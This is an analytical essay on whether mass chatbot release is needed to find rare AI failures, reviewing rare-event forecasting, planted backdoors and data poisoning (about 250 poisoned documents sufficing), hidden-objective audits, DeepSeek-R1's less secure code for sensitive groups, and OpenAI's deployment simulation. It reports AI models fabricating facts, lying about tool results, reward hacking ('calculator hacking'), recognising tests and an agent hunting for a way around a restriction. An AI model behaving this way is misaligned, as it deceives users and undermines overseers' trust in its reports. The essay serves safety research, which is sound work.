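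These results are good reason to be much less reassured by a small test that finds no failures, but they don't establish that anyone can forecast the failures of a mass-market chatbot. The simulated deployments were at most about 1,000 times larger than the tests, while going from 1,000 queries to 2.5 billion is a 2.5-million-fold increase. Jones and colleagues write that billions of queries would need "only slightly more extrapolation", which is true of the distance on a logarithmic chart but seems optimistic about the error.

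### When the test lacks a kind of query

The forecast also assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distributions differ. They note that attackers adapt and users find new uses for a model.

Even a fair sample can produce a misleading forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably include none of these, while ten billion prompts in deployment would include about a hundred. The developer's fitted line would then describe only the ordinary prompts, however well it fit them. If the model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on the rare ones, a better forecasting method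 cannot predict the rare scores from that test.

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, which they picked to illustrate a large error, they fitted a line to 250 prompts and extrapolated only eightfold, to the worst of 2,050 others. That forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

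Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high, and this difference may come from the queries. They produced all the queries about a substance by giving the same model the same instructions, so the queries were probably quite alike. Real people's prompts are a mixture of many kinds, some very rare. The offensive-word test is narrow, but it is a reason to be wary of results from synthetic queries.

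Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecaster, by training the model until its worst cases fall near the line. In an artificial game in which a model guards a password, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, where they tried to change the model as little as possible, the error fell by a factor of 3.2. The training can make a model more predictable but less safe. In one run without a constraint to prevent this, the forecast improved while the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The training also requires a large set of prompts like those the model will receive in use, which a developer lacks before release.

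### Estimating tiny probabilities directly

Other research tries to calculate the probability of a rare output without extrapolating from the worst test queries. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced the term *low-probability estimation* for the problem of estimating how often a model's output will have some property, over a precisely specified distribution of inputs, when random sampling would almost never produce an example.

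They used tiny models of one, two and four layers, artificial inputs such as random strings of code, and single-token outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

One approach was importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output and then corrects for how much the search favored them. If the search makes an input a thousand times as common as it would naturally be, each failure on that input counts as a thousandth of a failure. The other was to fit a distribution to the model's internal numbers and calculate how often they would produce the rare output, which requires no actual example of it. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both approaches beat random sampling.

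Searching may find nothing. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) note that importance sampling often returns an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest outputs, which a developer could mistake for safety. Their alternative breaks one very rare event into a chain of less rare ones, just as a one-in-a-billion event could consist of nine successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. It often beat the best earlier method based on internal numbers when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate. These experiments again used tiny models.

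Angell and colleagues extended importance sampling to conversational models. They altered a model's internal activity to make a less safe version, sampled replies from that version, and reweighted them to estimate how often the original would produce them. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The method also covered any reply that an automatic judge classified as harmful, not just one fixed sentence. It therefore removes a major weakness of the original forecasts, if the judge is accurate and the developer has access to the model's weights.

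Their results also show why the choice of queries matters. Having another chatbot reword the harmful requests, without trying to defeat the model's safeguards, often changed the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, it rose from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. This was an easy test, since the second group was only about twice as large and the random split meant it mostly contained rewordings of requests that were also in the first group.

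*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), by Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, extends rare-event estimation to commercial models whose weights are not public. They started with random prompts, then repeatedly kept and varied the ones that produced the most extreme replies, tracking how improbable each stage was. With as few as 200 runs, they estimated how often models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write excessively long answers. But they built the prompts mathematically from another model's vocabulary, and the estimates varied substantially depending on which model supplied it. They warn that their figures do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

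### What forecasting still needs from users

These methods considerably weaken the case for mass release when someone has already defined the failure. A developer can learn from a few thousand queries that a behaviour is likely to appear among a hundred thousand, and can address it before anyone is harmed. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimates that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within roughly 10% would take about ten million random samples without such methods. Targeted sampling could make that measurement practical in a laboratory.

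Active searching can't replace realistic queries, though. Jones and colleagues explain that a search may find failures too rare to matter, or miss important ones because it was aimed at the wrong place. To know which failures matter, the developer must know what people will ask. The natural source for this is records of earlier use, which deployment simulation uses directly. Williams and colleagues found that public collections such as WildChat are useful when private logs are unavailable, but don't replace representative production traffic.

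This supports releasing a model to some people, but not necessarily to hundreds of millions. Jones and colleagues suggest that a small trial could supply the queries, and that a developer could keep updating the forecast as use grows. The developer could then release a model to 10,000 people, forecast what would happen with 100,000, and expand only if the forecast was acceptable. The remaining advantage of mass use is that it includes kinds of query too rare to appear in the trial, which Schwarzer and Niekum show a forecast can miss.

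Like a classifier, each of these methods needs a definition of failure before it can start, whether a forbidden sentence, a list of offensive words or instructions to an automatic judge. Most of the experiments scored a single reply, so they would not detect harm that builds up over weeks of conversation. In March 2025, ChatGPT users sent Sam Altman puzzling emails that were signs of a failure. OpenAI could have forecast that failure only if it had already thought to measure it.

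## Experiments on failures that need an unusual trigger

If consumers never supply a failure's trigger, the failure stays hidden, however many people use the chatbot. This is a serious objection to relying on mass use to reveal failures only if a language model can behave well on almost every input and badly on one narrow kind, and consumers rarely or never supply that kind. Researchers have tested the first condition by planting triggers in models on purpose.

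### Planted triggers

In security research, a *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears only with a particular trigger. In the best-known demonstration, *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and vulnerable code when it gave a later year. They then applied the kinds of safety training that developers use, and the model still wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the later year.

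The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such a backdoor can remain after further training on examples of good answers, and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. It can also remain after adversarial training, in which researchers look for prompts that make the model misbehave and train it to answer them well. In some cases, adversarial training taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely. The models then looked safe in evaluations but still had the backdoor.

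A year is a useful example of a trigger because it can go from rare to common overnight. Suppose a chatbot with this backdoor receives the current date in its system prompt. Before the later year arrives, a user can set off the failure only by asking for code and mentioning that year, which few people do. From 1 January, every request for code contains the trigger. Chatterji and colleagues classed 4.2% of ChatGPT messages as computer programming, or about 110 million a day at the volume of June 2025. A tester who thought of changing the date could have found the failure within hours, even though the previous year's logs would have shown almost no sign of it.

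Hubinger and colleagues controlled their model's training, but an outsider who wants to plant a backdoor has to get text into the training data, much of which developers collect from the public web. Earlier research assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of that data, which becomes impractical as training sets grow. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, using proportionally more text for the larger models.

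The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it, but 100 documents were too few. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text and more than twenty times that proportion of the smallest model's, yet the attack worked about equally well on both.

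Souly and colleagues also tested how narrow a backdoor can be. They further trained an existing model to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger, then tried similar phrases, which generally had no effect. The result was similar when they trained a chatbot to comply with harmful requests only if certain words followed them. Users who come close to such a trigger would therefore usually see normal behavior, leaving the developer without partial failures that could help predict the full one.

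An attacker can also make the trigger as rare as they like. If it were a string of ten random lowercase letters, users would type the right string about once every 155 years, even if each of 2.5 billion daily messages contained a random string of that length.

These experiments show that a small number of poisoned documents can plant a backdoor, but they are weak evidence that released chatbots contain one. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant, and they describe earlier findings on that question as inconclusive. When they continued training the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. Gibberish and a change of language are also simple behaviours, chosen partly because they are easy to measure. A backdoor that makes an agent do something complicated might need more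 poisoned documents.

### Searching for something hidden

How much hidden behaviour a developer finds before release may depend on what the investigators can examine. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue an objective that it did not disclose, then asked four teams who did not know the objective to investigate. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not.

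Ordinary users have the same access as the team that failed, and most of them aren't looking for problems. A few million of them might still find something by chance that a small team missed. But the experiment suggests that a developer would learn more by giving a few investigators the weights and training data than by adding users who can only chat. Four teams, though, are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill.

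### From planted failures to natural ones

In all of these experiments, the researchers planted the failure themselves. They established that a bad behaviour can stay hidden until a narrow trigger appears, but they couldn't learn how often ordinary training produces such a behaviour by accident.

Accidental triggers may be broader than planted ones. An attacker chooses a phrase that nobody else will use and makes sure the model behaves normally without it, which nobody does in ordinary training. A strange association that a model picks up from its training text probably concerns something people write about, so people are likely to ask a chatbot about it too. Related words should also trigger the failure to some degree. Accidental failures of this kind should therefore appear in mass use more often than planted ones.

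This reasoning doesn't cover situations that the training text never contained, such as a newly connected tool or unusual control over other people's computers. Nobody has corrected the model's behaviour in those situations, and consumers may not create them for years. The reasoning also doesn't cover a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. Such a model would fail when it detects no test, which happens constantly in consumer use, so mass use should produce the failure quickly. If the model instead failed only when it could do serious damage unobserved, most consumer conversations would not trigger the failure.

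Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents, a tiny amount of web text, but these all repeated one pattern with a regularity that accidental text would rarely have. The small number therefore does not necessarily make accidents more likely.

### DeepSeek-R1's less secure code

DeepSeek-R1, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, had a conditional failure that probably nobody planted. According to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the model wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive.

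CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, prepared 50 programming tasks covering ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. Each task came with an instruction telling the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. The researchers tried 121 versions of this instruction, either leaving it as it was or adding details at the end that were irrelevant to the programming, such as that the code was for a financial institution or for a financial institution based in Tibet. They sent each combination of task and instruction five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts to each model.

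Another language model scored the security of every reply from 1 to 5. CrowdStrike compared the model's judgments with a person's on 85 replies and found that the model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time without any of the additions, and 27.2% of the time when the instruction said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%. The relative increase is 43%, or about eight more vulnerable replies per hundred.

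That comparison is not very strong evidence by itself. Each version of the instruction received 250 replies, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable replies, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also came from 250 independent replies, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in thirty, and CrowdStrike tried 121 versions. The stronger evidence is that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong each led to significantly less secure code. CrowdStrike also found the same biases, often more extreme, in a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's replies.

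A user who received one of the vulnerable replies could not have seen the pattern, partly because insecure code often works. In a follow-up experiment, CrowdStrike asked for a website for a Uyghur community and got a complete application with a sign-up form and a page for administrators. Anyone could open the administrators' page, because the model had not built a way to check who was logged in. In another case the model wrote seriously flawed payment code for a financial institution in Tibet and assured the user that it followed PayPal's best practices.

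A user who found the security hole would probably have treated it as an ordinary mistake, since the model made such mistakes in about a fifth of its replies anyway. With the Tibet instruction, 27 in every hundred replies were vulnerable, but about 19 of those would have been vulnerable without it, and nothing in the code shows which ones. Telling the two rates apart reliably takes security reviews of about 400 replies with the instruction and 400 without it. Users also have no reason to collect both kinds. A programmer at a Tibetan organisation might mention Tibet in every prompt, and one in Ohio might never mention it, so neither could compare the two.

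The same model had another failure that a single user could easily notice. It refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the code in detail, while Western models almost always complied. A user would see the refusal immediately and could test whether the mention of Falun Gong caused it by removing those two words from the prompt.

The finding about less secure code became public about eight months after DeepSeek-R1's release. *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, described the experiment on 17 September 2025. CrowdStrike published its full account on 20 November, ten months after release. In a podcast, CrowdStrike (2025) said that the research began with a question about the risks of using DeepSeek-R1 as a coding assistant. The discovery therefore came from a planned experiment, with no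 sign that a user's complaint led to it.

Wide release did help CrowdStrike rule out one possible cause, the filters in DeepSeek's app, because DeepSeek had published the model's weights and CrowdStrike could run the model itself. But releasing the weights to only a few dozen researchers would have allowed the same check.

CrowdStrike could not establish why the model behaved this way, but thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have deliberately trained it to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things. This could then have affected unrelated work such as programming. Researchers call this kind of unintended spread from narrow training *emergent misalignment*. The explanation is plausible, but nobody can confirm it without knowing how DeepSeek trained the model.

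This case only partly supports the objection that triggers may be absent from ordinary use. Tibet is an ordinary topic, so some users must have mentioned it. The case is better evidence that a failure can happen repeatedly in public without anyone affected being able to recognise it.

### What consumers ask for

The best evidence on which triggers consumers supply is the topic breakdown in Chatterji and colleagues' study of ChatGPT. These were the largest topic groups in mid-2025.

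| Topic | Share of messages | Typical requests |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | Tutoring, how-to advice, ideas, health and fitness |
| Writing | 24% | Editing, translation, emails, summaries |
| Seeking information | 24% | Facts, products, recipes |
| Multimedia | Just over 7% | Making or analysing images |
| Technical help | About 5% | Programming, calculation, data analysis |

Tutoring and teaching alone accounted for about a tenth of all messages over the year studied, more than twice as many as programming. By June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that practical guidance, writing and information-seeking are still the most common uses, while multimedia has risen to 7.8%.

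If ChatGPT had the same bias as DeepSeek-R1, and one in 100,000 of its programming messages mentioned one of the sensitive groups, users would supply the trigger about 1,100 times a day. They would receive about 90 more replies with vulnerable code each day than they otherwise would. Even an unusual subject therefore probably comes up in consumer use.

Unusual situations are more likely to be absent from chatbot conversations. Chatterji and colleagues also sorted messages by what the user wanted. About 49% asked for information or advice, 11% expressed a view or feeling, and 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something, most often a piece of writing. In nearly all of these exchanges, a person reads the reply before anything else happens. The model has few chances to work for hours without supervision, move large sums of money, or run a hospital's computers, so failures triggered by those conditions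 will hardly ever appear.

People do give AI systems longer and more independent work, but these figures leave out much of it. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* excludes business accounts and Codex, the company's agent for programming and other work, and says the data therefore probably underrepresent business and technical uses. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that in June 2026 agents produced 64% of the output tokens that the company's business customers received from Codex and ChatGPT. Among individual users the share was 16.5%, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026).

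Token counts overstate how many people are involved because an agent writes a lot for each request. Axios also reports that about 17% of active users at organisations outside OpenAI use Codex. A fairly small group of people therefore supplies the most unusual situations, and many of them are employees using their employers' accounts.

Even agents do much of their work on familiar tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's Claude models. About half of the actions Claude took through other software on Anthropic's public API were for software engineering, while finance, sales and customer service each accounted for a few percent, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls are to do*. Programming can be consequential, but it involves only a narrow range of the systems an agent might one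 day control.

### Whether dangerous situations arrive gradually

In most fields, engineers try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth (2022), an AI safety researcher, argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that if this process works for AI, humanity will probably survive, and that anyone who wants to prevent a catastrophe should therefore concentrate on the cases where the process fails.

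Two of his cases were already familiar: AI might become much more capable so suddenly that there is no second try, or a system might behave well to deceive the people watching it. He spends most of the essay on less dramatic cases.

People may not know what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that anyone can build in a garage. The generator works and the plans spread, but nobody has asked whether it can be turned into a bomb, and testing it as a power supply wouldn't prompt them to. With mass use, people would eventually learn that it can, because somebody would build the bomb.

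The harm may also take too long to appear in a short experiment. No short laboratory test could show what leaded petrol did to people, because the effects took decades of widespread use to become clear. This partly supports the case for wide release, since large-scale use revealed a harm that laboratories had missed. But a great many people had been exposed to lead by then, and a developer that learns about a failure this way learns too late to protect its first users.

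Wentworth argues that fixing failures can make the remaining ones harder to see. If a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages, they will stop the software from reporting errors, and it will fail silently. He thinks RLHF has the same effect. It rewards answers that look good to human raters, so it removes the failures they notice and leaves those they overlook. Ratings from more users will not correct this if those users overlook the same failures.

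In the sleeper-agent research, adversarial training meant to fix a problem concealed it, although the researchers had planted the problem themselves. Wentworth explains why RLHF should hide some failures but doesn't measure how many, so his claim that it is uniquely bad among safety methods goes further than his argument supports. Developers can also look for failures with planned experiments like CrowdStrike's, which don't depend on a user noticing anything.

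Advocates of iterative deployment can reply that new situations usually arrive gradually. OpenAI considers the steady increase in models' usefulness an advantage for safety, because people can get used to each improvement and report on its risks. On this view, an agent will manage a small shop's stock before it manages a national supply chain. If it tends to falsify records when it can't meet a target, the shopkeeper will be harmed first, and the developer can correct the problem while the damage is small.

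There is some evidence that the time agents spend working without interruption grows gradually. TechRadar reports that the longest uninterrupted runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, went from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. Someone whose agent runs for 40 minutes can encounter a failure that takes 35 minutes of work to appear, before anyone trusts an agent with a day-long task. The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's model spent an hour looking for a way around a restriction also fits this account, because OpenAI saw it during limited internal use.

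The reply is strongest for failures whose triggers come in degrees, such as the length of a task or the number of tools. It is much weaker when the dangerous condition differs in kind from earlier ones. Suppose an agent handles small payments honestly but would steal if it had both a large sum and a way to hide the theft. Ten million small payments would never include that combination, so the failure would not appear first at lower stakes. A tester could expose it by creating the combination with fake money, if the agent did not recognise the test.

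*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a response to Wentworth, asks whether developers could start with a fairly powerful AI that accepts correction in settings like those it was trained on, and work carefully towards one that accepts correction everywhere. It leaves the question open, but describes trying to build a superintelligence of that kind as reckless and likely to fail.

Gradual growth also has to be slow enough for people to act on what they see. DeepSeek-R1's insecure code took about eight months to become public. In the ten months to June 2026, the share of active users at outside organisations who used Codex rose from almost nothing to about 17%. If an agent like Codex had a failure as hard to notice as DeepSeek-R1's, many organisations could be relying on the agent before anyone found the failure.

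## What developers find in their conversation logs

A developer can compare thousands of conversations, so its logs should reveal some failures that no single user could recognise from their own. OpenAI published detailed results from a search of its logs in June 2026, when it announced deployment simulation, which uses an unreleased model to replay past users' conversations. The search worked well for failures that occur once in a few hundred or a few thousand replies. It could not find failures as rare as one in a million, and it left out much of the traffic where the most unusual failures are likely.

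### How deployment simulation works

Suppose people are using one model and the developer wants to know how a new one would behave in its place. Williams and colleagues, who tested the method at OpenAI, go through five steps:

1. They draw a random sample of users' messages to the old model. They keep the conversation up to each message and discard the old model's reply and everything after it.
2. The new model writes its own reply to each message, in an environment built to resemble the real product.
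3. An automatic auditor searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any important new kinds to their list and fix the instructions for a grader, a language model used as a classifier. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

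The forecast covers one reply in each conversation, and the old model wrote all the earlier replies. If the new model would gradually draw a user into a delusion, the simulation would show only how it answers someone who had been talking to the old model. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. But their graders judged only the final reply, so they had little chance of seeing harm that builds up over several replies.

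Using real conversations avoids a weakness of ordinary safety tests, which models can often recognise as tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each was ordinary use or a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the items from every conventional test suite. This shows that a separate copy of the model, reading the conversations afterwards, rarely took them for tests. That is slightly weaker than the claim in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* that the model doesn't realise it is being tested.

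GPT-5.2's reasoning gives similar evidence. It referred to being tested for good behaviour in 26.8% of runs in a suite that checks for scheming, but in only 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test should therefore misbehave about as often in the simulation as in real use, so developers have one less reason to wait until release to measure how often it misbehaves.

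The study covered four models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, all "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning before they answer. It used about 200,000 conversations each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and about 700,000 with GPT-5.4, a total of 1.3 million from August 2025 to March 2026. On an average day in June 2025, ChatGPT users sent about 2,000 times as many messages as there were conversations in the study.

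GPT-5 Thinking graded one reply in each conversation for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content that OpenAI prohibits, such as hate or help with self-harm. Most of the other nine are kinds of deception, and for these the grader could read the model's reasoning as well as its reply. Some of the definitions depend on that reasoning. A "fabricated fact", for instance, is a statement that the model presents as true although its reasoning indicates that it isn't. The logs contain evidence of this failure that users couldn't provide, however many there were, because they see only the statement.

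### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. If a behaviour occurred in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | Observed in GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed in GPT-5.4 |
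|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Reasoning that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

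"Lying about tools" means misreporting what a tool returned or inventing a result. GPT-5.4 did it about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation forecast almost exactly that increase. Developers would most want this kind of warning from the method.

Williams and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts got the direction of change right. Among prohibited kinds of content, they found 13 cases in which the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction in 12 of them (92%). The exception was sexual content in GPT-5.2, which became more common when the simulation had predicted a decrease. The true success rate could be well below 92%, because 13 cases is a small sample and nine of them came from earlier releases, for which OpenAI already had the results.

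OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, got the direction of change right in seven of the 13 cases. Three of its six misses concerned extremist content. None of the four models failed any difficult prompt on that subject, so the test showed no change, while the rate in real conversations rose, fell and rose again. These changes involved few replies, since even GPT-5.4 produced extremist content only 4.6 times in 100,000. Still, this is good evidence that ordinary users bring out failures that testers miss, even when the testers are trying hard to cause them.

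Williams and colleagues' simulation predicted GPT-5.4's failure rates about as well overall as simply assuming they would match GPT-5.2's. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where the rate changed less. That is some reason to trust it to warn of large changes, although a developer doesn't know before release which categories will change.

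The published GPT-5.4 forecasts also call for some caution, because OpenAI didn't have them when it decided to release the model. OpenAI describes them as pre-registered, meaning that the researchers filed them before they could see the results. The team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic, filed new forecasts on 20 April, and first looked at the results the next day. The published forecasts are the April ones, so nobody tuned them to the results.

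After looking at the results, Williams and colleagues found two mistakes in their comparisons. One made the difficult prompts seem less informative than they were. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 268, which made the assumption of no change look worse. With both corrected, the simulation beat the difficult prompts in six of nine categories instead of eight. They say the corrected result should not count as confirmation of their hypothesis.

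OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, included a forecast made before release. It estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with the harassment policy, which leaves 46.6 violations per 100,000. OpenAI expected fewer in practice because the product has safeguards besides the model's training. The graders later flagged 63.4 per 100,000. The revised April forecast, from the more realistic simulation, was further off at 36.5.

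A forecast that closely matches the result doesn't show that the graders are right, because the same graders produced both numbers. If they wrongly flagged 20 harmless replies in every 100,000 both before and after release, the forecast would look accurate even though both figures were too high. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had checked for earlier safety reports, and they acknowledge that the procedure behind their rates is imperfect.

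### An increase that only real use revealed

The figures for emotional reliance are probably the study's best argument for monitoring a model after release. The category covers replies that encourage harmful dependence on the chatbot or an exclusive relationship with it. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI tested it in long conversations with simulated users on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and reported that it did better than earlier models. The deployment simulation forecast a slight fall in emotional reliance, but in real conversations the rate rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000.

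The good test result is compatible with the rise in failures in real use, because the simulated users were deliberately difficult. A model can handle such users better than its predecessor did and still fail more often with ordinary people. But a developer that relied on either method before release would have expected an improvement.

If a behaviour becomes more common in the logs after a new model is released, the model is not necessarily the cause. Williams and colleagues tracked individual models from week to week and found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more while a single model was in use than it changed from one model to the next. The largest changes, however, occurred more often between models. OpenAI updates system prompts and other settings while a model is in use, and users' habits change too, so someone still has to establish whether a modest change came from the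 weights, the instructions or the users.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, sometimes used its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had looked something up. Its predecessor didn't do this. OpenAI calls the behavior calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic they studied.

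A user would have had trouble noticing this failure, because the sum could well be correct and a chatbot that appears to have searched the web looks, if anything, more careful than one that has not. So user complaints probably would not reveal it. But someone reading the log of what the model sent to the tool can see at once that it contains a calculation and no search.

OpenAI classes the behaviour as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, write that GPT-5.1 had learned to invoke search superficially. The fault therefore lay in what training had rewarded, so a developer could not fix it by repairing the browsing tool.

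Williams and colleagues retrospectively ran their automatic audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, using conversations that predated the model. They concluded that the audit would have revealed calculator hacking before release. None of the old conversations contained the behaviour, since GPT-5 had written the replies, but users' ordinary questions were enough to trigger it in GPT-5.1.

The method succeeded here, but on an easy case. The researchers already knew the answer, and they call the result limited evidence based on one fairly common behaviour. OpenAI reports that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study, which implies that it was more common than GPT-5.4's fabricated facts, which appeared in about three in a thousand replies. Even at that lower rate, a random sample of a thousand ordinary replies would very probably contain an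 example. The developer needed realistic questions to find the behaviour, but not hundreds of millions of users.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, a later model, was for the same behaviour. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, down from 11.0 for GPT-5.2. The observed rate was 35.2, 21 times the forecast and three times GPT-5.2's rate. If the model wrote 100 million replies a day, that would mean 35,200 cases a day instead of the predicted 1,700.

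Williams and colleagues considered two possible causes of the error. People might have asked GPT-5.4 different things than they had asked GPT-5.2, or the simulated environment might have differed from the real product. To rule out the first cause, they had GPT-5.4 answer a sample of its own users' messages in the simulation, and most of the error remained. They estimate that if the simulation had matched the real product perfectly, the largest error for any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

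They suspect the cause was technical. The simulation generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they say they have since fixed. If they are right, the method may be considerably better than this forecast suggests. But an error in the simulation can go unnoticed until the model is in use, and here the forecast erred in the dangerous direction.

OpenAI had listed the behaviour in GPT-5.4's system card as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". Based on its estimates, it concluded there that very significant increases in misbehaviour were unlikely, especially in the most concerning categories. Calculator hacking is hardly one of those, and a threefold rise may not count as very significant when the rate is still below one in 2,000. Still, OpenAI did not predict the increase, even though it already knew about the behaviour and was looking for it.

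### How rare a failure the samples can show

The rarest of the 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4's traffic, reasoning about being tested, occurred about once in 45,000 replies. A one-in-a-million failure would be more than 20 times rarer. OpenAI gives separate limits on what its samples can show for measuring a known failure and for ruling out a new one.

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure a known failure that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The samples from the three earlier models were about that size. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages contains one example on average and has a 63% chance of containing at least one. A developer might find the failure but could not say much about how common it was.

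The researchers wanted to be able to say that their audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations had missed no important new kind of failure. They assumed that the audit would detect any kind of misbehaviour with at least ten examples in the sample of 700,000. They calculated that a behaviour is almost certain to appear that often if it occurs in 0.00286% of replies, or about one in 35,000. A behaviour at that rate appears 20 times on average in such a sample, and the chance that it appears fewer than ten times is 0.5%. If there are up to ten such unknown kinds, the chance of missing any of them is at most 5%.

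The threshold is almost six times the limit for known failures because an auditor has no description of a new failure and is unlikely to recognise one from a single odd reply among 700,000. The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. That result is useful, but if the same limit applied to 2.5 billion messages a day, a new failure could happen about 70,000 times a day without contradicting it.

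The calculation also assumes that an auditor will spot any kind of failure that has ten examples in the logs. The main evidence for this is that the audit would have caught calculator hacking, but calculator hacking had far more than ten examples. An auditor might see fifty examples of a subtler failure and take them for unrelated mistakes. Insecure code, for example, would look that way to an auditor that didn't compare the users who received it.

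Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of a million. The chance is about 10%. They suggest a form of importance sampling, but this would not help with failures that depend on a new tool or ability, because it was not available in the old conversations.

A larger sample would lower both limits, but it would take a lot of computing. The researchers had a model reason at length about each reply, with separate instructions for each of 20 categories, so 1.3 million replies required 26 million judgements. Grading 2.5 billion replies a day this way would require 50 billion judgements a day and would probably use more computing than running the chatbot.

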